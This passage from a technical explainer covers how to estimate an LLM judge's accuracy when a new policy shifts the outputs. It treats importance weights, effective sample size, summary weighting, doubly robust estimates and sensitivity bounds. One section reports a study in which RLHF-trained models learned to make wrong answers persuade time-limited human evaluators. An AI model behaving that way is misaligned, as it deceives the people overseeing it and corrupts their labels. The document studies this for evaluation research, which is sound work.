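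An answer wins if the other m − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability F^(m−1). Any of the m draws could be the winner, so the weight is

w = m·F^(m−1).

F is uniform between 0 and 1 under the old policy if there are no ties. The average squared weight is therefore the integral of m²F^(2m−2), or m²/(2m − 1), and

ESS/n = (2m − 1)/m².

The KL divergence is log m − (m − 1)/m, which allows a comparison with the normal formula.

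| Answers drawn | KL (nats) | Exact ESS/n | Normal formula | Effective labels out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 44% | 28% | 2,188 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12% | 2.5% | 605 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3% | 0.2% | 155 |

At 64 draws, the KL divergence is slightly higher than in the 300-token row of the earlier table, but the audit set is worth 155 labels instead of 12. No weight can exceed m, which rules out the extreme weights that dominate the normal calculation. Answer length doesn't matter, because selection depends only on the text's score.

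The developer can estimate F by generating extra answers to each prompt from the old policy and counting how many score lower, which needs no human labels. They should not estimate the weight from the text's probability under a model trained to imitate the selected answers, because that model will also differ from the old policy in ways unrelated to the score, and each of those differences adds variance.

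### When the effective sample size looks healthy

The formulas above hold in the limit of a very large audit set. In practice, a developer computes ESS from the weights of the outputs in the set, which may not include those with the largest weights.

In the earlier example, one kind of answer makes up one in 10,000 of the old policy's outputs and 20% of the new policy's. Its weight is 2,000, and every other answer has a weight of 0.8. The limiting ESS is 0.25% of the sample size, or 2.5 for 1,000 labels. But about 90% of audit sets with 1,000 labels contain no such answer, so all their weights are equal and the computed ESS is 1,000. If a set contains one such answer, the computed ESS falls to about 2.

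Sanz-Alonso gives a general reason for this. The χ² computed from n weights can't exceed n − 1, so the computed ESS is at least 1 even when the formula gives one hundred-thousandth of a label. He also proves that if n is well below 1 + χ², there is at least an even chance that the average weight is too high or the sample's estimate of E1[w] is wrong. Since E1[w] determines the ESS, a developer needs roughly 1 + χ² labels just to find out how bad the overlap is.

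The estimated variance has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it by a sample size that doesn't depend on how different the two distributions are. That sample size is astronomically large in their proof, so the result is mainly a warning. But in their coin example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a run of a million samples, while the actual error was often much larger. They suspect a similar problem with self-normalised measures such as ESS but did not prove it.

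The next table shows roughly what a developer would see in a typical audit set of 5,000, again assuming 0.01 nats per token and normally distributed log weights.

| Tokens per answer | ESS by the formula | ESS computed from the set | Average weight | Largest weight's share of the total | Tail index | New outputs heavier than any in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 677 | 780 | 0.99 | 1% | 1.9 | 1% |
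| 300 | 12 | 70 | 0.92 | 8% | 1.1 | 12% |
| 1,000 | Less than 1 | 5 | 0.27 | 40% | 0.6 | 80% |

At 300 tokens, the computed ESS of 70 implies a standard error of about 5 points. This is a fair measure of the noise in the labels, given the weights in the set, but it leaves out the error from the 12% of the new policy's outputs whose weights are larger than any in the set. If the judge is right on only 50% of these outputs but 80% of the rest, the estimate will also be 3 or 4 points too high.

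The average weight reveals the failure at 1,000 tokens but could easily fail to reveal the one at 300, and it can't be used as a check if the developer knows the weights only up to a constant factor. Three other diagnostics measure the tail of the weight distribution directly.

**The largest weight's share.** Chatterjee and Diaconis propose dividing the largest weight by the sum of all the weights, averaging this share over repeated samples, and accepting the sample size n only if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. Repeating the calculation requires more text from the old policy but no more labels. They prove that the share must be small if the estimate has converged, but a small share doesn't guarantee convergence. In their counterexample, which is much like the rare kind of answer above, one outcome has half the probability under the new distribution, but the sample misses it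 and all the observed weights are equal.

The Hill estimator computes a tail index from the largest few per cent of the weights. It divides each of these weights by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of the ratios, and takes the reciprocal of that average. A low index means a heavy tail. If the tail followed a power law, an index below 2 would mean that the weights had infinite variance, and an index below 1 would mean that their average was infinite too. Exact density ratios average 1, so an index below 1 suggests that the audit set does not yet include the texts that hold most of the weight, or that the weights contain errors. By default, Landesberg and Narayan attach a warning to results with an index between 1 and 2 and don't rely on old data alone when it is below 1. They also require an ESS of at least 30%.

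**Weights of new outputs.** The most informative check is to generate a few hundred outputs from the new policy, compute their weights, and count how many exceed the largest weight in the audit set, as in the last column of the table. This comes close to testing the condition that Beh and colleagues derived. It also finds the rare kind of answer that the other diagnostics miss, because a fifth of the new outputs would have a weight of 2,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis doubted that practitioners could know enough about the target distribution to use their theorem, but developers can learn about it here by sampling the new policy as often as they like.

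### Raw weights in the Arena benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan measured values for ordinary chat responses on the Chatbot Arena benchmark, computing weights for the clone and three policies that differed from the base policy. Coverage in the table is the share of the base policy's responses that are about as predictable per token, under the new policy, as 90% of the new policy's own responses.

| New policy | ESS | Tail index | Coverage |
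|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 0.7% | 0.32 | 19% |
| Same model, different system prompt | 0.6% | 0.56 | 49% |
| Same model, told to be unhelpful | 0.4% | 0.13 | 26% |

If these percentages apply to all 4,961 responses, about 20 to 35 effective labels remain. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error would be 7 to 9 percentage points. The second row is the most discouraging for a developer, because the model was the same and its prompt still asked for helpful answers.

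The true loss of effective sample size may be greater. For a power-law tail with an index of 0.32, an audit set of any size would be worth only one or two labels. The experiments used 500 to 5,000 samples, and two labels are 0.4% of 500, so averaging over the sample sizes may explain the higher percentages. Part of the loss comes from errors in the log-probabilities, which had already reduced the clone's ESS to 26%. Landesberg and Narayan say they cannot cleanly separate the two causes.

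The weighted estimates, which were for average quality rather than judge accuracy, were of little use. Across all sample sizes, the self-normalised estimate ordered only 38% of policy pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Landesberg and Narayan attribute much of this to low coverage and advise against relying on old data when coverage is below 70%. They prove a minimum for the standard error of any such weighted estimate. If a region of text holds a share a of the new policy's outputs and b of the old policy's, the standard error is at least

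σ × (a/√b) × √(1 + χ²) / √n,

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the labels for any text in the region, and χ² measures how uneven the weights are within it. With a = 0.9, the coverage term a/√b is 2.1 for the larger model and 1.3 for the changed system prompt. Coverage alone would therefore only double the standard error at most, whereas an ESS of 0.6% multiplies it by about 13. Most of the loss must come from uneven weights among texts that the old policy does produce, so high coverage doesn't guarantee a usable estimate.

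## Weighting on a summary of the text, and predicting judge errors directly

Much of the variation in full-text weights comes from wording that has no effect on whether the judge is right. A developer can avoid this variation by weighting on a summary of the text, such as its length (as in the short-and-long example) or the judge's score. Or they can train a model to predict when the judge is right and average its predictions over fresh outputs of the new policy. Neither method needs new human labels, but both can be badly wrong if the features they use don't capture what makes the judge err.

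### Why summary weights vary less

Let u be the summary of an item, for example "long". The new policy's probability of producing u is the sum of P1(t), or P0(t) × w(t), over all items with that summary. Dividing by P0(u) gives the summary's own density ratio,

v(u) = P1(u) / P0(u) = E0[w | u],

which is the average full-text weight among the old policy's outputs with that summary. Taufiq, Cornish and colleagues (2023), in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, prove the same identity for off-policy evaluation, which uses records of an old policy's actions to estimate how well a new policy would do.

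By the law of total variance,

Var0[w] = Var0[v] + E0[ Var0(w | u) ].

The last term is never negative, so summary weights never have a higher variance than full-text weights. The formula for hidden reasoning was a special case, in which the full text is the reasoning and the answer, and the summary is the answer alone.

The developer can find v without the full-text weights, either by counting summaries in fresh outputs from each policy or by training a classifier on those summaries.

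The next table extends the running example to the case where the new policy's long answers often contain smooth-sounding mistakes that the judge misses.

| Answers | Share under old policy | Share under new policy | Full weight | Length weight | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.90 |
| Long, with a smooth-sounding mistake | 0.02 | 0.35 | 17.5 | 3.5 | 0.15 |
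| Long, without one | 0.18 | 0.35 | 1.94 | 3.5 | 0.65 |

With 1,000 labels, the length weights give an effective sample size of 390 and the full weights only 145. But the length weights still give an estimate of 69% for the judge's accuracy on the new policy, when the true accuracy is now 55%.

### The bias from what the summary leaves out

Among items with the same summary, the average of wC is the product of the two averages plus their covariance:

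E0[wC | u] = v(u) × E0[C | u] + Cov0(w, C | u).

Averaging over all summaries gives the true accuracy on the left and the summary-weighted accuracy as the first term on the right, so

summary estimate − true accuracy = −E0[ Cov0(w, C | u) ].

In the table, the covariance is zero among short answers and −0.7 among long ones. Long answers make up 20% of the old policy's outputs, so the estimate is too high by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14 points.

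If the new policy favours texts that the judge gets wrong over others with the same summary, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. Training on the judge's scores has this effect among bad answers of the same length, because it favours the ones that the judge overrates. Weighting on length alone will therefore tend to overstate the judge's specificity, and often its accuracy too. If the new policy instead favours texts that the judge gets right, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low.

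*Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) derives the same bias for average reward by comparing every pair of actions that share a summary. For judge accuracy, each pair of texts contributes the product of four numbers: the two texts' probabilities given the summary, the difference in the judge's accuracy on them, and the difference in their weights. The two kinds of long answer contribute 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 15.6 = 0.7. A summary therefore causes little or no bias if it nearly identifies the text, if the judge is equally accurate on all texts that share it, or if the two policies produce those texts in the same proportions.

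Landesberg and Narayan use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound a similar bias in their estimates of average quality. For judge accuracy, the bound is

|bias| ≤ √E0[ Var0(w | u) ] × √E0[ Var0(c | u) ].

The first factor is the square root of the variance that the summary removed, so a summary that removes more variance also allows more bias. The second factor is small if the judge's accuracy hardly varies among texts with the same summary. In the example, the factors are 2.09 and 0.067, and their product is the full 14 points.

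### Choosing a summary

Saito and Joachims call their method marginalised inverse propensity scoring, and they sometimes omit relevant features on purpose. In their experiments, the mean squared error of ordinary weighting grew more than 300-fold when the number of possible actions rose from 10 to 5,000. A little bias can be worth accepting to avoid that. In the example, full weights have a standard error of 4.4 points with 1,000 labels, much less than the length weights' bias. Length weights would have the lower mean squared error only with fewer than about 70 labels. On 1,000-token answers, where full weights may leave less than one effective label, only weights on a summary are usable.

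Weighting on a summary also relaxes the overlap assumption, because the old policy has to be able to produce every summary the new policy can, but not every text. If only the new policy can call a search tool, weighting on length lets old answers of similar length stand in for answers with search calls. But the audit set can't show whether the judge is equally accurate on both.

Taufiq and colleagues prove that using the outcome itself as the summary gives the lowest variance when the weights are known exactly. For judge accuracy, the outcome is C, which the developer can't observe on the new policy's outputs. The developer could estimate the weight for a correct verdict as the average full weight of the items the judge got right. But multiplying that average by the share of correct verdicts in the same audit set gives exactly the plain estimate, so the variance is no lower.

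A useful summary therefore has to be computable without human labels. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes its summary from the intermediate outputs of a model trained to predict rewards, instead of choosing one by hand. The equivalent for a judge is a model trained to predict C. If its prediction equalled c(t), the true chance that the judge is right, weighting on the prediction alone would remove the bias completely, because the judge would be equally accurate on all texts with the same prediction.

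### When the prompt and the judge's score are enough

In one idealised case, a very small summary gives the full-text weights exactly. Suppose a developer trains the old policy to maximise the judge's score S(x, y), minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the old policy. For a given prompt x, this objective is

Eπ[S] − β × KL(π ‖ π0) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*),

where

π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) × e^(S(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

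and Z(x) is the average of e^(S/β) over the old policy's answers to the prompt. The term β log Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and the last divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Its density ratio is

w = e^(S(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Two answers to the same prompt with the same score therefore have the same weight, even if the judge overrates only one of them. The covariance within each summary is zero, so weighting on the prompt and the score introduces no bias. It also doesn't reduce the variance, because the summary weights equal the full-text weights. For a pair of answers, the summary is the prompt and both scores.

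Best-of-n selection on the judge's score has the same property, since an answer's chance of winning depends only on its rank among answers to the same prompt. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) places both policies in a larger class, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old one times a non-decreasing function of its score, and the function may differ between prompts. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), earlier work proved that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to the KL-regularised optimum.

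Judges that give only a few different scores produce ties. Let F be the share of the old policy's answers to the prompt that score no higher than the given answer, and G the share that score strictly lower. If the system draws m answers and picks at random among the top scorers, *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) gives the weight as

w = (F^m − G^m) / (F − G).

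If a pass-or-fail judge passes half of the answers and the system draws four, a pass gets a weight of 1.875 and a failure gets 0.125. If the system breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the shorter answer, the weight also depends on length. It still can't exceed m, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves for such rules.

The prompt matters because Z(x) differs between prompts. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* points out that weights based on the score alone are exact only if Z(x) is the same for every prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, the judge's score is 0 or 1, and e^(1/β) is 4.

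| Prompts | Answers passed under old policy | Weight of a pass | Weight of a failure | Judge accuracy on passes | Judge accuracy on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 90% | 80% |
| Hard | 10% | 3.1 | 0.77 | 50% | 80% |

The judge's accuracy falls from 81.0% on the old policy's answers to 79.4% on the new policy's. Weighting on the score alone gives 81.8%, so it moves the estimate in the wrong direction. A developer can avoid this by having the old policy generate extra answers to each prompt in the audit set and using their scores to estimate Z(x). This needs no human labels, though the estimate will be noisy if β is small and a few high scores dominate the average.

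### How real training departs from the exact optimum

Actual training only approximates π*. An update that makes one confident, well-formatted answer more likely will usually make similar answers more likely too, including some with lower scores. Answers with the same score can then have very different weights. If the judge overrates the style that training picks up most easily, the covariance will be negative and the estimated accuracy too high.

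The ratio can also depend on other quantities by design. If the reward includes a length penalty or comes from a different judge, the summary must include the total reward the policy was trained on. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a version of best-of-n that adds the original model's log-likelihood to the reward, so the weight also depends on that likelihood. It also describes a method that uses the reward model to adjust the choice of each token. The weight then depends on the scores of the unfinished text as well as the final score.

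The argument also requires the old policy to be the KL penalty's reference model. If an unrelated model wrote the audit set, the weight includes the ratio between that model and the reference model, which depends on the whole text. The argument still holds if the old and new policies are both exact optima for the same score and reference model but with different values of β, because the reference model cancels and their ratio depends only on the prompt and the score.

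A developer with log-probabilities can test without labels how close the new policy is to the exact optimum. At that optimum, two answers to the same prompt should have log weights that differ by their score difference divided by β. With β = 0.1 and scores 0.2 apart, the log weights should differ by 2. If the actual differences are often 8 or −5, something other than the score accounts for most of the change in policy, or the log-probabilities are unreliable.

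Landesberg and Narayan did not train any of the policies in their Arena benchmark on the judge's score, so there was no reason to expect the score to capture the differences between them. They smoothed the full-text weights into rising or falling functions of the score and chose the combination with the lowest variance. For the three policies that differed from the base policy and its clone, the effective sample size rose from under 1% to between 82% and 95%. But the weighted estimate ordered only 47% of policy pairs correctly by their average grade from GPT-5, slightly worse than guessing.

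The typical error in average quality did fall by 84%, to about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure excludes the deliberately unhelpful policy, and the other policies seem to have had similar average grades. Nearly equal weights would give all of them nearly the same estimate, which would be close to each true value but useless for ordering the policies. Choosing the lowest variance favours such weights, so the smoothing may have contributed to the poor ordering, along with low coverage and unreliable log-probabilities.

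### Predicting the judge's errors

The alternative to weighting has three steps. The developer fits a model ĉ(t) on the audit set that predicts the chance that the judge is right on item t, generates N fresh outputs from the new policy, and averages the predictions:

Â = (1/N) Σ ĉ(t), summed over the new policy's outputs.

The model's inputs can include the text, the judge's score and any measure of the judge's confidence. If the model only records the judge's accuracy in each of a few groups, the estimate is the same as from self-normalised summary weighting, which is 69% in the first version of the running example.

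The methods differ when the model generalises across groups. Suppose the longest answer in the audit set has 800 tokens, and the new policy writes many answers of 1,200 tokens. Weighting has no labels to use for those answers. A logistic regression that fits 90% accuracy at 100 tokens and 60% at 800 will predict 35% at 1,200. That estimate is good if the trend continues, but 25 points too low if accuracy levels off at 60%. The audit set has no data that could distinguish the two cases.

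The bias of direct prediction is the model's average error on the new policy's outputs, which equals E0[w(ĉ − c)]. Errors therefore matter most on heavily weighted texts, which are rare in the audit set. The model may also have few judge errors to learn from, only 160 if there are 1,000 labels and the judge is 84% accurate. In the version with smooth-sounding mistakes, the audit set contains about 20 long answers with such a mistake, and the judge is right on only three of them. A language model similar to the judge would probably have trouble recognising these answers for the same reason the judge does.

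*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) studies almost the same problem in medicine, estimating how accurate a fixed prediction model is in a new population when only the old population has outcomes. One application used 25,825 participants in a lung cancer screening trial to estimate how well a diagnostic model would perform among eligible people across the United States, represented by 189 survey participants without outcomes. The model's estimated mean squared error was 0.052 with weighting and 0.049 with direct prediction, and the standard error was 53% larger with weighting. Direct prediction was therefore more precise, but without outcomes for the survey participants, the comparison can't show which estimate was closer to the truth.

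Direct prediction performed best in the Arena benchmark. Landesberg and Narayan predicted GPT-5's grades from the judge's score and the response's length. Their predictions ordered 94.4% of policy pairs correctly, compared with 90.9% for the raw judge scores. This test is easier than estimating a level of accuracy, because an equal error for every policy would not change the order. Four of the ten pairs were also easier to order because they included the unhelpful policy, which had much lower grades than the rest.

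The confidence interval must include the uncertainty from fitting the predictor. When Landesberg and Narayan treated the predictor as fixed, their 95% intervals contained the true average only 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting it on resampled data and correcting for bias raised this to about 95%. These figures also exclude the unhelpful policy.

### Combining predictions and weights

A doubly robust estimate starts with the average prediction and uses the weighted audit set to correct it:

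Â = (1/N) Σ ĉ(t) + (1/n) Σ ŵ(t) × [C − ĉ(t)].

The first sum is over the new policy's N outputs and the second over the n items in the audit set. If the predictor is right, its errors in the audit set average zero for every kind of text, so even bad weights leave the estimate correct on average. If the weights are right, the second term estimates the predictor's average error on the new policy and removes it. In the example with smooth-sounding mistakes, the estimate settles at these values as labels are added:

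| | Weights use the full text | Weights use only length |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor recognises the mistakes | 55% | 55% |
| Predictor uses only length | 55% | 69% |

The correct answer is 55%. The general formula for the bias is

E0[ (ŵ − w)(c − ĉ) ],

the average product of the two errors. Guerdan and colleagues use this in their proof that the method gives valid confidence intervals. It is enough for the product of the two error sizes to shrink faster than 1/√N, so each error can shrink more slowly than that. This makes flexible models such as neural networks easier to use.

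Shimizu and Forastiere (2023), in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, combine predictions with summary weights and show that the resulting estimator is unbiased under weaker assumptions than summary weighting alone requires. For judge accuracy, the bias comes from the covariance between the full weight and the predictor's errors instead of between the full weight and C, so the predictor only has to explain differences in judge accuracy among texts with the same summary. Even a predictor that explains only part of these differences can reduce the bias. If it predicts 35% accuracy on long answers with a smooth-sounding mistake and 63% on the other long answers, the bias falls from 14 points to 6. This combination is probably the most practical option for long responses, because it doesn't require full-text weights.

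### Evidence on doubly robust estimates

Morrison and colleagues tested the doubly robust estimate in 1,000 simulated datasets. The unweighted estimate of the prediction model's error was 12% too low. Weighting was biased when its model of the two populations was wrong, and direct prediction was biased when its model of the outcomes was wrong. The doubly robust estimate was unbiased when only one of these models was wrong. All three methods were biased when both models omitted the same squared terms.

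Guerdan and colleagues presented a test on language-model outputs at ICLR 2026, but they estimated average ratings, not judge accuracy. Their predictor used ratings from AI-simulated personas with particular demographic characteristics. The data were 1,000 conversations from PRISM with 50 GPT-5 ratings each, and 300 from DICES with 25 human ratings each. In PRISM, the labelled conversations were on controversial topics and the target conversations had no set topic. In DICES, the labelled conversations had one type of harm and the target conversations had several. They also changed the mix of raters and removed some ratings to imitate raters dropping out.

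| Method | PRISM: average error (scale 1–100) | PRISM: intervals containing the truth | DICES: average error (scale 1–4) | DICES: intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Direct prediction | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Doubly robust, with directly fitted weights | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Direct prediction gave reasonable averages but intervals that were far too narrow. The doubly robust intervals were nearly twice as wide on PRISM and much more reliable. But their reliability depended on the predictor's inputs. They reached their nominal 95% coverage on both datasets only when the persona ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the ratings used as the truth. In these tests, Guerdan and colleagues made the persona ratings by adding controlled error to the true ratings. On DICES, the persona ratings that GPT-5 itself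 produced had a correlation of only 0.43 with people's ratings, and GPT-4o mini's had a correlation of only 0.23.

In the Arena benchmark, the best doubly robust estimate ordered 94.1% of policy pairs correctly, slightly fewer than the 94.4% for direct prediction. With unsmoothed full-text weights, the figure was about 79%. Landesberg and Narayan conclude that the weighted term added noise when the policies overlapped so little. Guerdan and colleagues had an easier weighting problem, because they compressed each conversation to 15 numbers and varied the shift by mixing some target conversations into the labelled set.

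The Arena result is also a weak test of the correction itself. Landesberg and Narayan weighted the difference between two fits of the same predictor, one trained on all the graded answers and one on only some of them. An error shared by both fits would cancel out. The formula above could reveal such an error because it compares the predictions with actual labels.

### What double robustness doesn't protect against

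The weights and the predictor often fail together, because a developer who uses the same text embedding for both will miss the same features in each, as in the bottom-right cell of the running example's table. Computing the weights from log-probabilities and the predictions from a text model makes a shared omission less likely, but those weights depend on the full text, so the high variance returns.

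A good predictor removes only part of that variance. In the running example, with 1,000 labels and full weights, a correct predictor lowers the standard error from 4.4 points to 3.1. The remaining error comes from annotators' disagreement on similar texts, which the weights still multiply. A predictor based only on length gives a standard error of 4.7 points, slightly worse than weighting without a predictor.

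If the new policy produces texts that the old one never does, no audit item can correct the predictions for those texts. The doubly robust estimate then relies on extrapolation for them, as direct prediction does. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) notes that, for missing data in general, no estimate for the unobserved part is strongly robust if it uses only the observed data.

Both parts of the estimate also assume that the old labels give the right chance of a correct verdict for each text, or for each value of the features used. Guerdan and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and leave relaxing it to future work. If people would now label the same answers differently, the predictor will have learned the old preferences, and the weighted correction will compare its predictions with labels that reflect them too. The two parts can then agree closely on an outdated judge accuracy.

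## When the shift also changes which answers humans prefer

Importance weighting assumes that people would label the new policy's texts as they labelled similar texts from the old policy. Suppose this assumption fails in the running example, and the judge agrees with people on only 40% of the new policy's long answers, compared with 60% of the old policy's. The judge's accuracy on the new policy is then 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 55%, but weighting the old labels by length still gives an estimate of 69%.

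Several different changes could produce that 40%. Weights based on the full text correct for some of them and do nothing about others.

### Four causes of the same error

The full-text column below shows where the estimate would settle with enough overlap and unlimited labels.

| What changes for the long answers | Length weights give | Full-text weights give | Actual agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
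| Specialists replace the original raters | 69% | 69% | 55% |
| More answers contain smooth-sounding mistakes | 69% | 55% | 55% |
| Fewer answers are correct | 69% | 55% | 55% |
| More wrong answers persuade the raters | 69% | 55% | 55% |

**New raters or new standards.** In the audit set, the judge and the original raters both passed 90 of the 200 long answers and both failed 30, so they agreed on 120. Suppose specialists now fail 40 of those 90 because they notice errors that the judge and the original raters missed. Agreement falls to 80 of 200, or 40%, even though the answers haven't changed. No choice of weights can correct for this, or for a change in the original raters' guidelines or tastes.

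**Differences in the text that the weights ignore.** The smooth-sounding mistakes from the earlier example also lower the judge's accuracy on long answers to 40%. People still judge any given text the same way, so weights based on the full text give the right figure, while weights based on length don't. Landesberg and Narayan describe a similar failure in which the prompts stay the same but the new policy's style interacts with the judge's biases, so a given score no longer corresponds to the same quality. For example, when GPT-4o mini graded its own solutions to a set of programming problems, its calibrated scores were too high by 0.065 on average.

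The judge's accuracy can also change because the new policy gives a different share of correct answers, even if the judge's two error rates stay the same. The judge passes 90% of correct long answers and fails only 30% of incorrect ones. If one in six of the new policy's long answers is correct, instead of half, the judge's accuracy on them falls from 60% to 1/6 × 0.9 + 5/6 × 0.3 = 40%. The same thing can happen in pairwise comparisons when the new policy wins less often against a fixed baseline. Full-text weights correct for this because the raters see only the text, so a change in how often they approve must come from a change in what the policy writes.

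Human labels become less accurate if the new policy is better at making wrong answers look right, because raters will approve more of those answers. The raters would still give any particular text the same label as before, so full-text weights correctly estimate how often the judge agrees with them. But when the raters have been misled, their agreement with the judge is a poor measure of whether the judge is right.

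### When the new policy misleads the raters

The last of these has happened under a standard training procedure. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models and asked people to evaluate outputs from before and after training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the human labels could be checked against them.

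Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the models' correctness. The last column of the table, calculated from the evaluators' error rates, shows the accuracy a developer would measure for a judge that was always right.

| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong outputs that people approved | Errors in all human labels | Measured accuracy of a perfect judge |
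|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of people's verdicts on such arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 57.1% → 41.5% |
| Questions | Model of Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 59.2% → 51.8% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 68.7% → 54.3% |

A perfect judge would therefore seem to get worse by 7 to 16 points, while a judge that made the same mistakes as the raters would seem to get better. For example, in the programming task, the evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the two-test check but only 0.49 with the full set of tests that defined correctness. If the two sets of tests had been competing judges, the two-test check would have scored higher against the human labels despite being the worse judge.

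The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds compared with 540), so reduced effort doesn't explain the result. Most individual evaluators' error rates rose, so a few easily misled people don't explain it either. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem. Developers who train a policy on their judge's scores run a similar risk, because the judge may have learned the same weaknesses from the same kind of raters.

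The old audit set would also provide little information about such outputs. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, whereas some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests. Full-text weighting would have to put most of the weight on the few old programs whose errors were equally hard to notice.

The study covered only two tasks, and the evaluators all worked under a time limit. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' ability, so the study doesn't show how much better experts with more time would have done. The models were also small by present standards, and the size of the effect could be quite different in current models.

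### Why old labels and new texts can't reveal the change

In the specialist example, if both policies draw their long answers from the same distribution, no feature can distinguish one policy's long answers from the other's. The judge's accuracy on the new policy is 69% if the specialists agree with the original raters, and 55% if they mark down 40 of every 90 long answers that the judge and the original raters passed.

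The developer has the old texts with their labels, the new texts, the judge's verdicts on both, and perhaps both policies' log-probabilities. These data look the same in both cases, because the cases differ only in labels that nobody has collected. Any estimate calculated from the data therefore has the same distribution in both. The judge's accuracy is 69% in one case and 55% in the other, a gap of 14 points, so the estimate's average error must be at least 7 points in at least one case.

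More old labels would not help. With 100 times as many, the standard error would fall from 2.5 points to 0.25, and the estimate would settle at 69% whichever case was true. The confidence interval would be very narrow but could be far from the true accuracy. That accuracy could also be lower than 55%. If nothing is known about the new labels on long answers, the judge could be right on all or none of them, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 27% to 97%.

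A classifier can detect when the new policy's long answers read differently from the old policy's, but only new labels can show whether the difference affects the judge's accuracy.

### How wrong the estimate could be

A developer can't tell from the old data how much the labels have changed, but can assume a limit on the change and work out the range of accuracies it allows. The limit can be stated in odds, the chance that the judge is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Odds are convenient because multiplying or dividing them by any positive number keeps the accuracy between 0% and 100%.

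Suppose the odds in each group may rise or fall by a factor of at most Γ. If the judge's accuracy in a group was c under the old labels, its accuracy under the new ones lies between

c / [c + Γ(1 − c)] and Γc / [Γc + 1 − c].

With Γ = 2, the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 82% to 95% on short answers and from 43% to 75% on long ones. Weighting these by the new policy's shares of short and long answers gives an overall accuracy between 55% (0.30 × 0.82 + 0.70 × 0.43) and 81% (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.75).

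| Largest change in the odds (Γ) | Possible accuracy on the new policy |
|---|---|
| None (1) | 69% |
| 1.2 | 65% to 72% |
| 1.5 | 61% to 76% |
| 2 | 55% to 81% |
| 3 | 46% to 86% |

Sampling error widens the range further. With 1,000 labels, extending the range for Γ = 2 by 1.96 standard errors at each end gives about 50% to 85%.

The developer can also run the calculation in reverse to find how large a change in the odds is tolerable. If the judge must be right at least 60% of the time, the estimate of 69% is high enough, apart from sampling error, as long as the odds have changed by a factor of less than about 1.55. The developer then has to decide whether a larger change is plausible.

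In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the odds that a perfect judge would agree with the evaluators fell by factors of 1.4 to 1.9. Those figures compare all of one model's outputs with all of another's, and some of the change might disappear within groups of similar text. A factor of 2 still looks like a reasonable allowance for a policy trained on human approval. To choose an allowance for a change of raters, a developer who has had two groups label the same outputs can compare the judge's odds of agreeing with each group.

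The limit Γ is an assumption, and the actual change in the odds can exceed it. When the judge's accuracy on long answers falls from 60% to 40%, its odds of being correct fall from 1.5 to 0.67, a factor of 2.25, which is above the limit of Γ = 2. The true overall accuracy of 55% still lies just inside the range for Γ = 2, but only because the judge's accuracy on short answers did not change.

### Holding the judge's error rates fixed instead

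A different assumption makes it possible to detect one of the four changes without new labels. The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* lets the share of correct answers change but holds the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed. The paper uses it to estimate a policy's quality, but the same numbers also give the judge's accuracy:

accuracy = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × specificity,

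where θ is the corrected share of correct answers.

If only one in six of the new policy's long answers is correct, the judge would pass 73.3% of them, compared with 80% of the old policy's. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.3, the correction estimates the share of correct long answers as θ = (0.733 + 0.3 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.3 − 1) = 1/6. The judge's estimated accuracy is then 40% on long answers and 55% overall, which matches its true accuracy. Length weights don't capture the change because they don't use the judge's verdicts on the new outputs.

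However, the method is sensitive to small errors. The denominator here is only 0.2, so an error of 1 point in the pass rate moves θ by 5 points and the estimated accuracy on long answers by 3 points.

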